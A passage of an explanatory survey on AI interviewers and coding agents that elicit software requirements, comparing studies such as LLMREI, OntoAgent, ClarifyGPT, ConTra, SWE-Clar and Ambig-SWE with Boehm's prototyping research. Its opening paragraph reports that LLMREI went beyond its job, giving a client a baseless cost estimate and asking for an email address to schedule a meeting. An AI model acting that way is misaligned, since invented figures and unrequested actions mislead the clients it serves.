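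LLMREI went beyond its job in two other incidents. When one client asked what the project would cost, it gave a baseless estimate. It also asked a client for an email address so that it could schedule a follow-up meeting. The made-up price could do more damage, because a client might use it to decide whether to go ahead.

### Probing questions written by a model

Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the smaller job of writing the next question for a human interviewer to ask. They hired four interviewers with at least two years' experience in the software industry. The interviewers held 14 conversations with people about how they find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails or clinics.

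These human interviewers also asked many standard questions. Of the 146 questions the researchers analysed, 71 made sense without anything that came before. Korn counted about 40% of LLMREI's questions as independent of the client's answers with the short prompt, and 57% with the long prompt. The two teams used different definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

In the first comparison, GPT-4o was given the conversation that preceded each of 20 interviewer questions and wrote its own question in response. Members of the public rated either the human questions or the model's, without knowing which set they had. GPT-4o's questions scored about 0.2 points higher on a six-point scale for relevance, clarity and how informative the answer would be, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

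For the second comparison, the researchers compiled 14 known mistakes in probing and wording questions, many of them from Bano's list. GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions designed to avoid one mistake at a time. Raters compared the questions in pairs and preferred GPT-4o's in 87 of 128 cases (68%). They also rated its questions significantly more relevant, clear and informative.

GPT-4o may have won more clearly the second time because it knew about the mistakes, or because the human questions were worse. The first set of human questions came from live interviews. The second came from one analyst who had not taken part in those interviews and had to write a large batch, which the researchers acknowledge may have been tiring. Shen and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o's questions with and without the guidance about mistakes.

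Nobody answered the new questions either, so the raters had to guess which ones would draw out useful information. Someone who has never run a clinic can judge whether a question is clear, but may not know whether the answer would reveal anything the interviewer had missed.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to avoid all 14 mistakes at once. By the model's own assessment, only 1 of 30 questions avoided them all, though 28 avoided at least 11. It did worst at looking for alternatives to what the interviewee had said, which 27% of its questions did. 60% kept to one kind of requirement, so stacked questions were a problem here too. A perfect score may not be a sensible goal, because a question that clears up a vague word, looks for alternatives and uncovers an unstated assumption is unlikely to be short.

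### OntoAgent's map of topics

A well-worded question is of limited use if the interviewer never raises the right topic. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes OntoAgent, which chooses a topic first and then has a language model word the question. It works from a three-level map. Experts supplied the top level, which for websites is interaction, content and style, and a language model filled in the other two from descriptions of existing website projects. Search might be one topic, with filters and sorting rules as the details to ask about.

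The interview then works as follows.

1. OntoAgent ranks the topics by how closely they relate to the client's first request.
2. Before each question, it ranks the remaining details again in light of the client's answers and asks about the one at the top.
3. If the client rejects a topic, for example by saying that the site needs no login, it drops all the details under that topic.
4. After several rejections in one part of the map, it asks whether the client needs anything else of that kind. If not, it drops that whole part.

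Jin and colleagues tested OntoAgent on 101 incomplete requests for websites. A simulated user played the client in interviews of up to 20 turns. They tested LLMREI's two prompts on the same requests, along with a prompt based on Shen's list of mistakes. The table shows the share of hidden requirements that each method found. All the methods in it used GPT-5.1.

| Method | All | Interaction | Content | Style |
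|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special guidance | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| LLMREI, long prompt | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
| LLMREI, short prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| Guided by known mistakes | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

OntoAgent found 17 percentage points more than the next best method, a relative gain of 33%. Nearly all of the gain came from style, meaning how the website should look. It was only four points ahead on interaction and was one point behind on content.

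The map's top level probably explains this. Style is one of its three main branches, which match the three categories of hidden requirements in the test. The other methods hardly ever asked about appearance. A one-line reminder to ask about it might have closed much of the gap, but Jin and colleagues did not test one.

When OntoAgent used the map without ranking the topics, it found 41% of the hidden requirements, fewer than the prompt based on known mistakes did. Ranking the topics against the client's first request raised this to 58%. An interviewer who has only 20 turns and works through a long list in a fixed order may never reach what the client cares about.

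LLMREI's two prompts again found almost the same share of requirements in Jin's test, but the long one took much longer to find them. It scored 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards early discoveries, compared with 0.49 for the short prompt. Both found a far smaller share than the 60.9% that LLMREI had elicited from students. Jin's test counts only requirements missing from the first request, while the students' briefs also contained obvious ones that a client would mention straight away.

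GPT-5.1 was much newer than GPT-4o, but without guidance it found only 13% of the hidden requirements. Jin and colleagues also ran OntoAgent on six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and OntoAgent found 55% to 68%. The method therefore mattered more than which of these models was used, although stronger models have come out since.

Like any prepared list of questions, the map can miss unusual requirements. It is built from ordinary websites and contains ordinary features, so it would not prompt a question about the two bicycles kept back for regular customers.

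### Pretend clients and real respondents

Jin and colleagues also had six students play the salon and ski resort clients. The students rated OntoAgent 5.9 out of 7 for effectiveness, compared with 5.1 for the next best chatbot. They had read the briefs, so they could notice when an interviewer missed something, which a real client often can't. But six students is a very small sample, and each was interviewed by four chatbots, so the earlier interviews may have affected how they answered and rated the later ones.

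A bigger limitation is that a brief describes a need somebody has already put into words. The student playing a salon owner does not have to work out what the salon needs, and has none of the habits that become too familiar to mention after years of running one. When LLMREI asked what software the ski resorts already used, one student promised to check with their team. There was no team, so the study could not show whether a real manager would have returned with an answer.

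Pretend clients also have nothing at stake. Korn and colleagues acknowledge that their students had no real interest in the software, and this probably affected which faults appeared. Students may accept suggestions more readily than clients who have to pay for them, and may get bored sooner than someone whose business depends on the result. Simulated users, by contrast, have no other work to get back to, so a test that relies on them is unlikely to reveal that a chatbot gives up when a client loses interest.

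*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 40 university students were interviewed about how they look for help with their studies. Each student was randomly assigned a trained human interviewer or a chatbot. Answers in both groups scored an average of 4.9 out of 5 for relevance. Answers to the human interviewers were slightly more specific (3.8 compared with 3.5) and 38% longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbot still collected more text overall because it asked more questions.

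With 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the human interviewers. But the chatbot used a small open model, and a current one might do better. AInterviewer partly addresses the problem of early endings. The researchers write the main questions in advance, and if someone declines to answer one, the chatbot moves on to the next instead of ending the interview.

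These students were not asking anyone to build software. Nobody had a complete list of what they could have said, so the researchers could judge the answers they received but not what the interviews missed. The same problem would arise with real software clients, who may not realize what they left out until they have something to try.

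## Building a prototype instead of asking

If clients notice what they left out only when they have something to try, a developer can give them a prototype early. A prototype is a rough working version of a program that the developer builds to learn from and may then throw away. In the 1980s, building one took more work than asking because people had to write the code. An AI agent can now write several in minutes.

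### Seven teams and one product

For *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) gave seven student teams in a graduate course at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten weeks to write the same interactive program for estimating the cost of a software project. Four teams worked from a written specification, and presented their requirements in week 3 and their design in week 6. The other three wrote neither document but had to demonstrate a prototype in week 5.

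*Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of such studies, reports that the course leaders gave every team feedback on its document or prototype. Both groups therefore learned what their "client" thought before they finished. They differed in whether the client had reacted to a document or to a working program.

*Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) gives the averages below. Ratings are out of 10, and robustness means protection from crashes and lost data.

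| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per team | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The prototyping teams worked about 45% fewer hours and wrote about 40% less code. Their programs were rated higher on ease of use and ease of learning but lower on functionality and robustness. The four ratings added up to almost the same total for both groups.

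Some of the saving in hours came from the make-up of the teams. The prototyping teams averaged 2.3 members and the specifying teams 2.75, so the saving per person was closer to a third. The prototyping teams also had more programming experience, an average of 53 months compared with 36.

The prototyping teams may also have saved time by promising less. Kwan and Berry report that specifying teams treated a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while prototyping teams would add it only if they had time. The prototyping teams seemed to know better how much work a feature would take because they had built a rough version.

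The researchers rated the programs themselves. They had reviewed the teams' work during the course, so they presumably knew which approach had produced each program. The product also suited prototyping, because a published book already contained the formulas and roughly 70% of the code was for the user interface. It is hard to tell from a document whether a screen will be confusing. A program that mainly does calculations might gain less from a prototype.

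Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggest that both approaches work because developers are thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when they write the final program. If so, a draft could help the developer even if the client never sees it.

Boehm and colleagues recommended combining the approaches in most large projects. Mathiassen and colleagues tried this in 1990 with two student teams in Aalborg, Denmark, who built the same product. Their programs scored higher than those of both earlier groups on all four ratings. But these students had better computers, fewer competing courses and a strong interest in the experiment, and they worked longer hours. Mathiassen and colleagues warned against comparing the scores directly.

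Evidence from commercial software also supports showing work early. MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti studied 29 products from 17 internet companies, and Kwan and Berry report that the products that got market feedback earlier tended to be better. A panel of industry observers judged the quality, but the companies supplied the development histories from memory.

A document can serve as a prototype. Kwan and Berry describe a drawing program that Lihua Ou wrote with Berry as the client. Berry insisted that Ou write the user's manual first, and it went through eleven versions. The manual took almost five months instead of the planned two, but the coding took less than two months instead of four, and the project finished on time. Berry had already used earlier prototypes of the program, which probably made it easier to picture the program from the manual. A client who had never seen anything similar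 might have approved the first version.

### Recognising a wrong result

A client who describes the right result in advance has to think of every case that matters, including those so familiar that they are easy to overlook. The bicycle shop's owner did not think to mention the two bikes kept back for regular customers, but would probably notice if a draft screen listed them as available.

A draft also helps clients who have not yet decided what they want. Someone who asked for "funny posts" can react to a sample feed. Boehm and Basili write in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that the requirements for interactive systems often emerge from prototyping. They argue that developers should not discourage the resulting changes by treating them as avoidable mistakes.

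However, a client who spots a wrong result may not know the rule it breaks. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on 64 tasks in which the simulated user did not know everything the task required. In one, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, so the user asks for a module that retries the payment. But the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so the module charges customers twice.

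The user finds out when the shop charges an order twice, and complains. The agent might fix the reported case without making sure that the shop charges every order exactly once. Liu and colleagues found this kind of partial repair in many of the failures they examined.

Agents could submit their work up to four times and were told about one problem after each failed attempt. The eight strongest models fixed 45% of the reported problems in their next submission and another 15% in the one after that, leaving 40% unfixed after both. When the same models had a full specification from the start, they met 84% of the requirements behind those unfixed problems. This means they could usually meet the requirements but had not inferred them from the reported problems.

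An agent that receives a complaint about a draft may therefore still need to ask a probing question, such as whether a customer should ever pay twice. It could also investigate. In the payment example, the agent could have found the problem before delivering anything, because the shop's records showed that the timed-out orders had already been charged.

### The cost of late fixes

The main economic argument for asking first is that mistakes become much more expensive to fix as a project goes on. Boehm made this claim in 1976 and developed it in a 1981 book. A 1988 article by Boehm and Philip Papaccio reported that a requirements mistake could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once the software was in use, the highest ratio McConnell had seen when he wrote *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001). McConnell's explanation was that changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds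 of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

A ratio that high would justify a lot of questions. Suppose a question costs about as much as an early fix, and a late fix costs 100 times as much. Asking is then worthwhile if more than one question in 100 catches a mistake. If a late fix costs only five times as much, more than one question in five has to catch a mistake.

Boehm later accepted that the lower ratio was more realistic for some projects. In 2001, Boehm and Basili wrote that late fixes are "often" 100 times more expensive. They added "often" because the ratio was more like 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Good design could also reduce the ratio in large systems by confining most changes to small parts of the program.

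*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the evidence for the claim and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. The book relied on data from large systems of the 1970s, and the original data points are no longer available. One NASA report listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book was based on real project data, and several of the others used invented examples.

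Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged the time they spent finding and fixing mistakes. The table covers mistakes made while writing the requirements, and its last column gives the time within which developers fixed 90% of them.

| Stage at which developers fixed the mistake | Median time | 90% fixed within |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the requirements | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
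| Tests of individual parts | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Tests of the parts together | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Tests of the whole system | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

Late fixes took longer in the last two rows, but fixing times varied so much that none of the differences was statistically significant. Across all types of mistake, the only significant increase was a threefold one, for mistakes made in planning and fixed during tests of individual parts. The data are hard to reconcile with a general rule that delay multiplies the effort of fixing a mistake by 100, though they do not prove that delay has no effect.

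These projects may have been unusually good at containing mistakes. They all used a disciplined method with frequent reviews, and two of the researchers worked for the organization that had developed it. Most of the projects were also small, and half lasted about two months or less.

The biggest gap in the data is that it stops before delivery, so it leaves out the work of adding hidden requirements that nobody noticed until the client used the software. A good question could prevent those oversights. Menzies and colleagues point out that earlier studies had reported steep increases even before delivery, so the absence of any in their own data is still informative.

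The old ratio is therefore a poor reason for an agent to ask about every detail of a small program it is writing from scratch. There is more reason to ask when other work will depend on the program, or when customers will use it before anybody checks it.

### Finding questions by comparing programs

When drafts are easy to produce, an agent can also use them to decide what to ask. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) built ClarifyGPT, an early system that did this, for short programming tasks.

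1. A language model writes some test inputs, and ClarifyGPT alters them to produce many more.
2. The model writes several programs from the same request, and ClarifyGPT runs them all on the same inputs.
3. If the outputs match, ClarifyGPT asks nothing. If they differ, the model compares the programs, works out which part of the request is unclear and asks about it.
4. The model writes the final program using the client's answer.

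Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop asks for a program that charges "€2 for each hour a bike is late". A model might write these two versions:

```python
import math

def fee_a(minutes_late):
    return 2 * math.ceil(minutes_late / 60)

def fee_b(minutes_late):
    return 2 * (minutes_late // 60)
```

The first charges for every hour that has started, and the second only for full hours.

| Minutes late | Program A | Program B |
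|---|---|---|
| 60 | €2 | €2 |
| 90 | €4 | €2 |
| 120 | €4 | €4 |

A test with only 60 and 120 minutes would not show the difference, but one with 90 minutes does. The agent can now ask, "What should a customer pay for a bike that is 90 minutes late?" The owner can answer without reading any code or thinking about rounding. This kind of concrete case exposes an incorrect disambiguation, and the agent found it by running the programs, without having to think of it during an interview.

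An open question is better than a choice between €2 and €4, because the owner might give an answer that neither program allowed for. It could be €3, because the shop charges by the minute, or nothing, because customers get two hours' grace.

Mu and colleagues had ten people use ClarifyGPT with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. On one set of programming exercises, the share of correct programs rose from 71% to 81%. But programs can also produce different outputs because one of them has a bug, and ClarifyGPT may then ask about a request that was already clear.

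*ConTra* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by starting with the questions. For the bicycle shop, a candidate question might be whether part of an hour counts as a whole hour. ConTra writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it, so if one program has a bug and charges €200, the other two outvote it. ConTra keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs for at least one input.

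Before running any programs, ConTra drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. After each reply from the client, it checks which remaining questions are still worth asking.

Fang and colleagues tested ConTra on 419 underspecified programming tasks, each with a list of questions that an agent should ask, and 80 complete tasks that needed no questions. Agents could ask up to five questions per task. The table averages the results for four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question counts as "useful" if it matches one on the list that the agent has not already covered.

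| Method | Share of its questions that were useful | Share of listed questions it asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 42% | 19% |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 33% | 24% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| ConTra | 45% | 38% |

ConTra did best on both measures, but it missed most of the listed questions, and more than half of the questions it asked were not on the list. In a separate test with a smaller model, ConTra and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each asked questions on 5% of the complete tasks, while OpenHands, an open-source agent, asked on 32.5%.

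Running the programs explains only part of ConTra's success. Removing this step for GPT-5-mini lowered the share of useful questions from 36% to 28%, although ConTra found slightly more of the listed questions. Removing the check after each reply lowered the share further, to 21%. Much of the improvement therefore came from tracking what the client had already settled, which does not require candidate programs.

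Better questions also led to only slightly better programs. GPT-5.5's final programs were correct 64.6% of the time with ConTra, compared with 62.5% when the model decided whether to ask. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gain was about one percentage point. The models may often have guessed the right answer without asking, or failed to implement it after asking.

### When a draft cannot replace a question

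Comparing programs cannot reveal an assumption that they all share. Suppose the bicycle shop never charges regular customers for late returns. If every candidate program charges everybody, they will all give the same output for every input and all be wrong. Generating more programs with the same model may only repeat the assumption. ConTra has a better chance of finding the problem because it considers questions before it writes programs, but the model still has to generate a question about whether anyone is exempt.

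The choice of inputs matters too. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that when ConTra finds no difference between two answers, that does not prove they are equivalent. ConTra may not have tried an input that, like 90 minutes, would reveal a difference.

Reviewing drafts also takes the client's time, even when writing them takes almost no effort. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that lists the decisions the agent made while writing a program. For 40 tasks that each changed a single function, the plugin listed 262 decisions, between six and seven per task. The list was informative because the agent's own reports had left out 116 of these decisions, but someone still had to read it.

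In one demonstration, a developer asked the agent to add support for Brotli, a format for compressing web pages. The agent wrote the change in 40 seconds, and the plugin then took 90 seconds to report five decisions. One was whether to add only Brotli or every format that another piece of software supported. A programmer can probably answer that question, but the owner of a bicycle shop would find it much easier to say what a customer should pay after 90 minutes.

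A draft can also anchor the client, who may start improving it instead of asking whether it is the right thing to build, much as a chatbot's suggestions can steer a client. The shop's owner, shown a neat draft of the daily email about late bikes, might only ask for larger type. A second draft would help only if it differed in the right way, and it could just be another email. It is safer to ask about the goal first.

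Finally, a draft is easy to discard only if it has not yet had real effects. The agent can run the late-fee program on last month's rentals without charging anyone, and the owner can check the results. A payment module that goes straight into use will charge real customers twice before the owner sees the mistake. The owner can refund the money, but customers will already have seen the charge, and some may have missed another payment because of it.

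## Coding agents given incomplete freelance commissions

An agent that asks questions before it builds also has to decide when it has asked enough. In SWE-Clar, the agent can question a simulated client for as long as it chooses, but then has to deliver working software without any more help. Li and colleagues, several of whom work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, based the 100 tasks on real Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000.

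### How the test works

Li and colleagues started with 122 jobs that had at least eight milestones and 20 messages. They kept 100 that an agent could do without the client's own accounts and that automatic tests could grade, which ruled out design work. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify 512 requirements critical to delivery, about five per job, from the original requests and the messages between clients and freelancers. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency.

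Each task has three stages.

1. The agent reads an incomplete request, looks through a workspace of files and data, and questions the simulated client. The client knows all the requirements. A supervisor, which is another language model, reviews each reply before the agent sees it.
2. The agent writes the software from what it has learned. It passes the task only if the software passes every test.
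3. In a separate run that also starts from the end of the first stage, the agent answers a question about each requirement. A judge gives one mark for a correct answer, half a mark for an incomplete one and nothing for a wrong one.

The last two stages are separate because the questions give hints. A question about which cancellations qualify for a refund might alert the agent to a rule it had missed, and its software would then improve.

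GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, plays the client, the supervisor and the judge. It is also one of the nine models tested.

| Model | Tasks passed | Single requirements met | Score on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 85.9% | 81.3% |
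| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 82.4% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |

GPT-6 Astra did best but failed a third of the tasks. With only 100 tasks, each pass rate has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the top few models could be due to chance.

All nine models met more than three-quarters of the individual requirements, but a client usually needs every one met. If GPT-6 Astra had an independent 88.5% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it would meet all five only 54% of the time. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in some tasks.

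### How much the questions helped

Li and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models without letting them ask questions, and again with the full requirements from the start. The table shows the share of tasks they passed.

| Model | No questions | Questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking questions therefore closed 62% of the performance gap between having only the request and having the full requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, it closed 52%. Both models still failed at least a quarter of the tasks when given the full requirements, so missing information did not cause all their failures.

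The 6% probably understates how useful a client would find software written without questions. The tests run every program in the same way and require particular names for its inputs and outputs, which the agent often has to ask the client for. A person could cope with a column called "refunded" instead of "refund_status", but an automatic test would fail the program. Some of the 43-point gain may therefore come from learning such conventions rather than what the client wanted the software to do. Even without asking anything, GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements.

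### Stopping too soon

When the agents stopped asking, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. SWE-Clar sets no limit on questions, so the agents, like the students in Madrid, could have continued. Li and colleagues count 4,418 questions in their saved conversations. If these all come from the main comparison, agents asked about five questions per commission. Each question could cover several related points, but five is still very few for a job worth thousands of dollars.

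These percentages understate how much information the agents had, because a requirement counts as disclosed only if the client has explained every important part of it, and agents could also get information from the files. GPT-6 Astra answered 404 of the 512 questions correctly, although the client had fully disclosed only 249 hidden requirements to it.

The rules of the conversation may also have encouraged agents to stop early. They had instructions to ask focused questions, preferably about one decision at a time, and not to open with a generic questionnaire about the whole project. If an agent asked for all the requirements at once, the client had to ask which part to discuss first. SWE-Clar's client, like those in Madrid, volunteered nothing, whereas a real client might answer "What else should I know?" with something the agent would never have thought to ask about.

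Agents also missed requirements under the different rules of *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which had them rebuild 480 open-source projects from short, vague descriptions and let them ask up to 16 questions per project. Six models uncovered 44% to 74% of the hidden requirements, and on average they used 71% to 95% of their allowed questions.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) spreads the missing information among 26 simulated colleagues in a software company. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a topic to the colleague responsible for it, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One problem was that agents did not follow up on questions that had been put off. A human analyst might write such questions down, and an agent could also keep a list.

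Agents do much better when there is less to find out. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed information from small programming puzzles, and the best agent recovered 95% of the missing technical details over a conversation. A puzzle about sorting a list has only a few details that could be missing, and their absence is easy to notice. An agent building a booking system, by contrast, has to think of refunds before it can ask about them.

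Allowing more questions may not help. Peng and colleagues raised the question limit from 16 to 24 for one model, GLM-5.1, on 50 smaller projects. The share of hidden requirements it uncovered rose from 64% to 71%, but the share of tests its programs passed fell from 37% to 34%. The drop is small, but the extra answers did not produce better software. The extra questions also missed the hidden requirements more often.

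### Misunderstanding the answers

Agents sometimes got a requirement wrong even after the client had explained it in full. Depending on the model, they gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of these requirements and incomplete answers on another 2.4% to 14.9%.

Mishandling a requirement the client had disclosed was a smaller problem than failing to ask. Only 14 of GPT-6 Astra's 108 incomplete or wrong answers were about hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed, but those 14 included 8 of its 19 wrong answers. A missing explanation usually led to an incomplete answer, which the agent might still fix by making a sensible choice while coding. A wrong answer is more worrying because the agent may confidently build the wrong thing, as a human analyst does after resolving an ambiguity incorrectly.

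Agents also failed to build things they had understood. In one task, the software had to report an error if it received badly formed historical data, but return an empty result if the history was valid but empty. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this rule correctly. However, its program first converted whatever it received into a list, which turned one kind of invalid data into a valid empty list, so the program never reported the error.

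This was the main reason the best model, GPT-6 Astra, failed. Its software failed the tests for about 57 of the 512 requirements, and Astra had answered the question correctly for about 39 of those. GPT-5.6 Luna had answered correctly for only about a third of the requirements its software failed. This suggests that better questions would help Luna more than Astra, although Li and colleagues did not test Astra with the full requirements. When Xuan did so on a different set of tasks, Astra's test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but it completed no more assignments, because an assignment counted as complete only if everything worked.

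How an agent receives information can matter as much as whether it receives it at all. Peng and colleagues expanded the original description with every answer the simulated user could have given. Four of the six models still did worse than they did with a single coherent specification that had much the same content. The researchers also gave GLM-5.1 example inputs and outputs as files it could run. It could already get the same examples by asking, but having them as runnable files raised the share of tests it passed from 37% to 62%.

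That is a large gain from a simple change. An agent can check its program against an example such as "90 minutes late costs €4". Agents could turn each of a client's answers into a small test before coding, though Peng and colleagues supplied the examples and did not test whether agents can write good ones themselves.

### Asking before coding or during it

Li and colleagues compared the main version of SWE-Clar, in which agents ask all their questions before coding, with one in which they could switch between questions and code throughout the job. Both models did much worse with the extra freedom.

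| | Questions before coding | Questions at any time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | 49% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: score on the questions | 71.8% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | 39% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: score on the questions | 73.2% | 50.9% |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30 tasks when it asked first that it failed when it could ask at any time, and the reverse happened on 7 tasks. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3.

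Li and colleagues suggest that the agents lost track of what was current. An agent that starts coding early has to make assumptions. When a later answer contradicts one of them, the old assumption remains in the conversation and the code, and the agent may confuse it with the real requirement. The lower scores on the questions fit this explanation.

The earlier paper *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) also supports this. It found that performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when models received an instruction over several messages instead of all at once. The models made assumptions early, attempted a final answer too soon and then relied on it too heavily. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) partly attributes the drop to the simulated users, who did not correct the models' mistaken assumptions as a real person might.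 This objection applies less to SWE-Clar, whose client corrects a false assumption if the agent mentions it.

But a simpler possible explanation is that agents ask less when they are free to start coding. In the second version, they could still have asked all their questions first. A separate stage for questions may have made them more thorough, just as a structured interview helps an inexperienced analyst. Li and colleagues do not compare how many requirements the agents uncovered in the two versions, so the results cannot distinguish this explanation from confusion. Either way, the experiment supports giving these models a separate stage for questions, but it does not show that late questions are harmful in themselves.

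The experiment also covered only GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, which were among the weakest of the nine models. Stronger models might keep better track of changing requirements, though there is some evidence that they struggle too. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 75 tasks in which a simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements one at a time. GPT 5.5 solved 48% of the tasks when it had the full requirements at the start, but 25% when they arrived gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 51% to 27%.

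Forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up roughly a third of the problems the researchers identified when they examined the failures. This fits the idea that agents lose track of requirements. However, SWE-INTERACT compares gradual disclosure with having everything at the start, which even extensive early questioning would not guarantee. It therefore cannot show how well these models would have done if they had asked first.

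Asking first also works only if the agent can tell what to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with requests for information from a database. In one, the user wants to count "quick pit stops" in motor races but doesn't say how fast a quick stop is. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of such gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. SWE-Clar's agents could inspect the client's files before asking, so its results do not support asking before looking. The best time to ask may also depend on what is missing, as Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found for long office tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*.

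The original Upwork conversations suggest that clients can answer many questions early. Of the requirements missing from the first request that came up later, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, measured from the first message to the last. Li and colleagues warn that message timing does not show when the freelancer began coding.

The other 31% are harder to settle at the start. Some clients may have thought of these requirements only after seeing part of the software, and some changed their minds during the job. SWE-Clar's client has all the requirements from the first message, and only the final version of any that changed. It can therefore answer early questions that the real client might not have been able to answer yet. This gives early questions an advantage that they would not always have in a real job.

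### The simulated client's mistakes

SWE-Clar's client has the full requirements but still makes mistakes. The supervisor asked it to revise its replies to 561 of the 4,418 questions, and 53.5% of those first drafts were wrong. Revision corrected most of the wrong drafts but introduced errors into a few correct ones, so about 10% of the 561 final replies were wrong.

Without the supervisor, at least 300 wrong replies, about 7% of the total, would therefore have reached the agents. The true number is probably higher, because Li and colleagues checked only the replies that the supervisor had sent back. The supervisor is the same model as the client, so it may have missed the mistakes that this model is most likely to accept as correct.

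Many of the other drafts the supervisor rejected were accurate. It was told to reject replies that left out something the agent had asked for or revealed too much that the agent had not asked about. The second rule keeps the test fair, since an agent should not get credit for requirements the client volunteers. But it also removes a normal part of talking to a client, who might answer a question about cancellations and then add that the shop treats regular customers differently.

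Changing the simulated client can change the results considerably. Peng and colleagues tested one agent, GLM-5.1, on ICAE-Bench with three different models playing the client. Its programs passed between 27% and 41% of the tests, depending on the client model. The agent uncovered the most requirements with the client model that led to the lowest pass rate.

The user's manner may also affect the results. Raghavendra and colleagues based their simulated user on the most common kind of developer in a large collection of real coding sessions, who writes short messages and fusses over details. When they replaced it with a neutral user who gave requirements when asked, four of the five models solved more tasks. The gains were only three to seven percentage points on 75 tasks, so they could be due to chance. Still, they suggest that cooperative users make agents look slightly better.

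The choice of jobs probably makes the agents look better than they are, too. The jobs include no design work, and AI interviewers hardly ever ask about visual style, as *ReqElicitGym* (2026) also found. An agent commissioned to build an attractive website might therefore miss even more than SWE-Clar suggests.

### When asking is optional

SWE-Clar's agents had instructions to ask the client about anything missing, so the test shows how well agents ask when told to, but not whether they would ask on their own.

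*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with older models. It used 500 reports of problems in open-source software, each detailed enough for a programmer to fix the problem. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each report that left out the important details. Agents received either the full report or the summary, without being told which, and could question a simulated user who had the full report.

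The researchers tried three versions of the instructions. In the mildest, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise go ahead. In the strongest, they said success depended on having all the relevant details. The table gives the ask rate, the share of tasks in which the agent asked at least one question.

| Model | Mild: vague summary | Mild: full report | Strong: vague summary | Strong: full report |
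|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |

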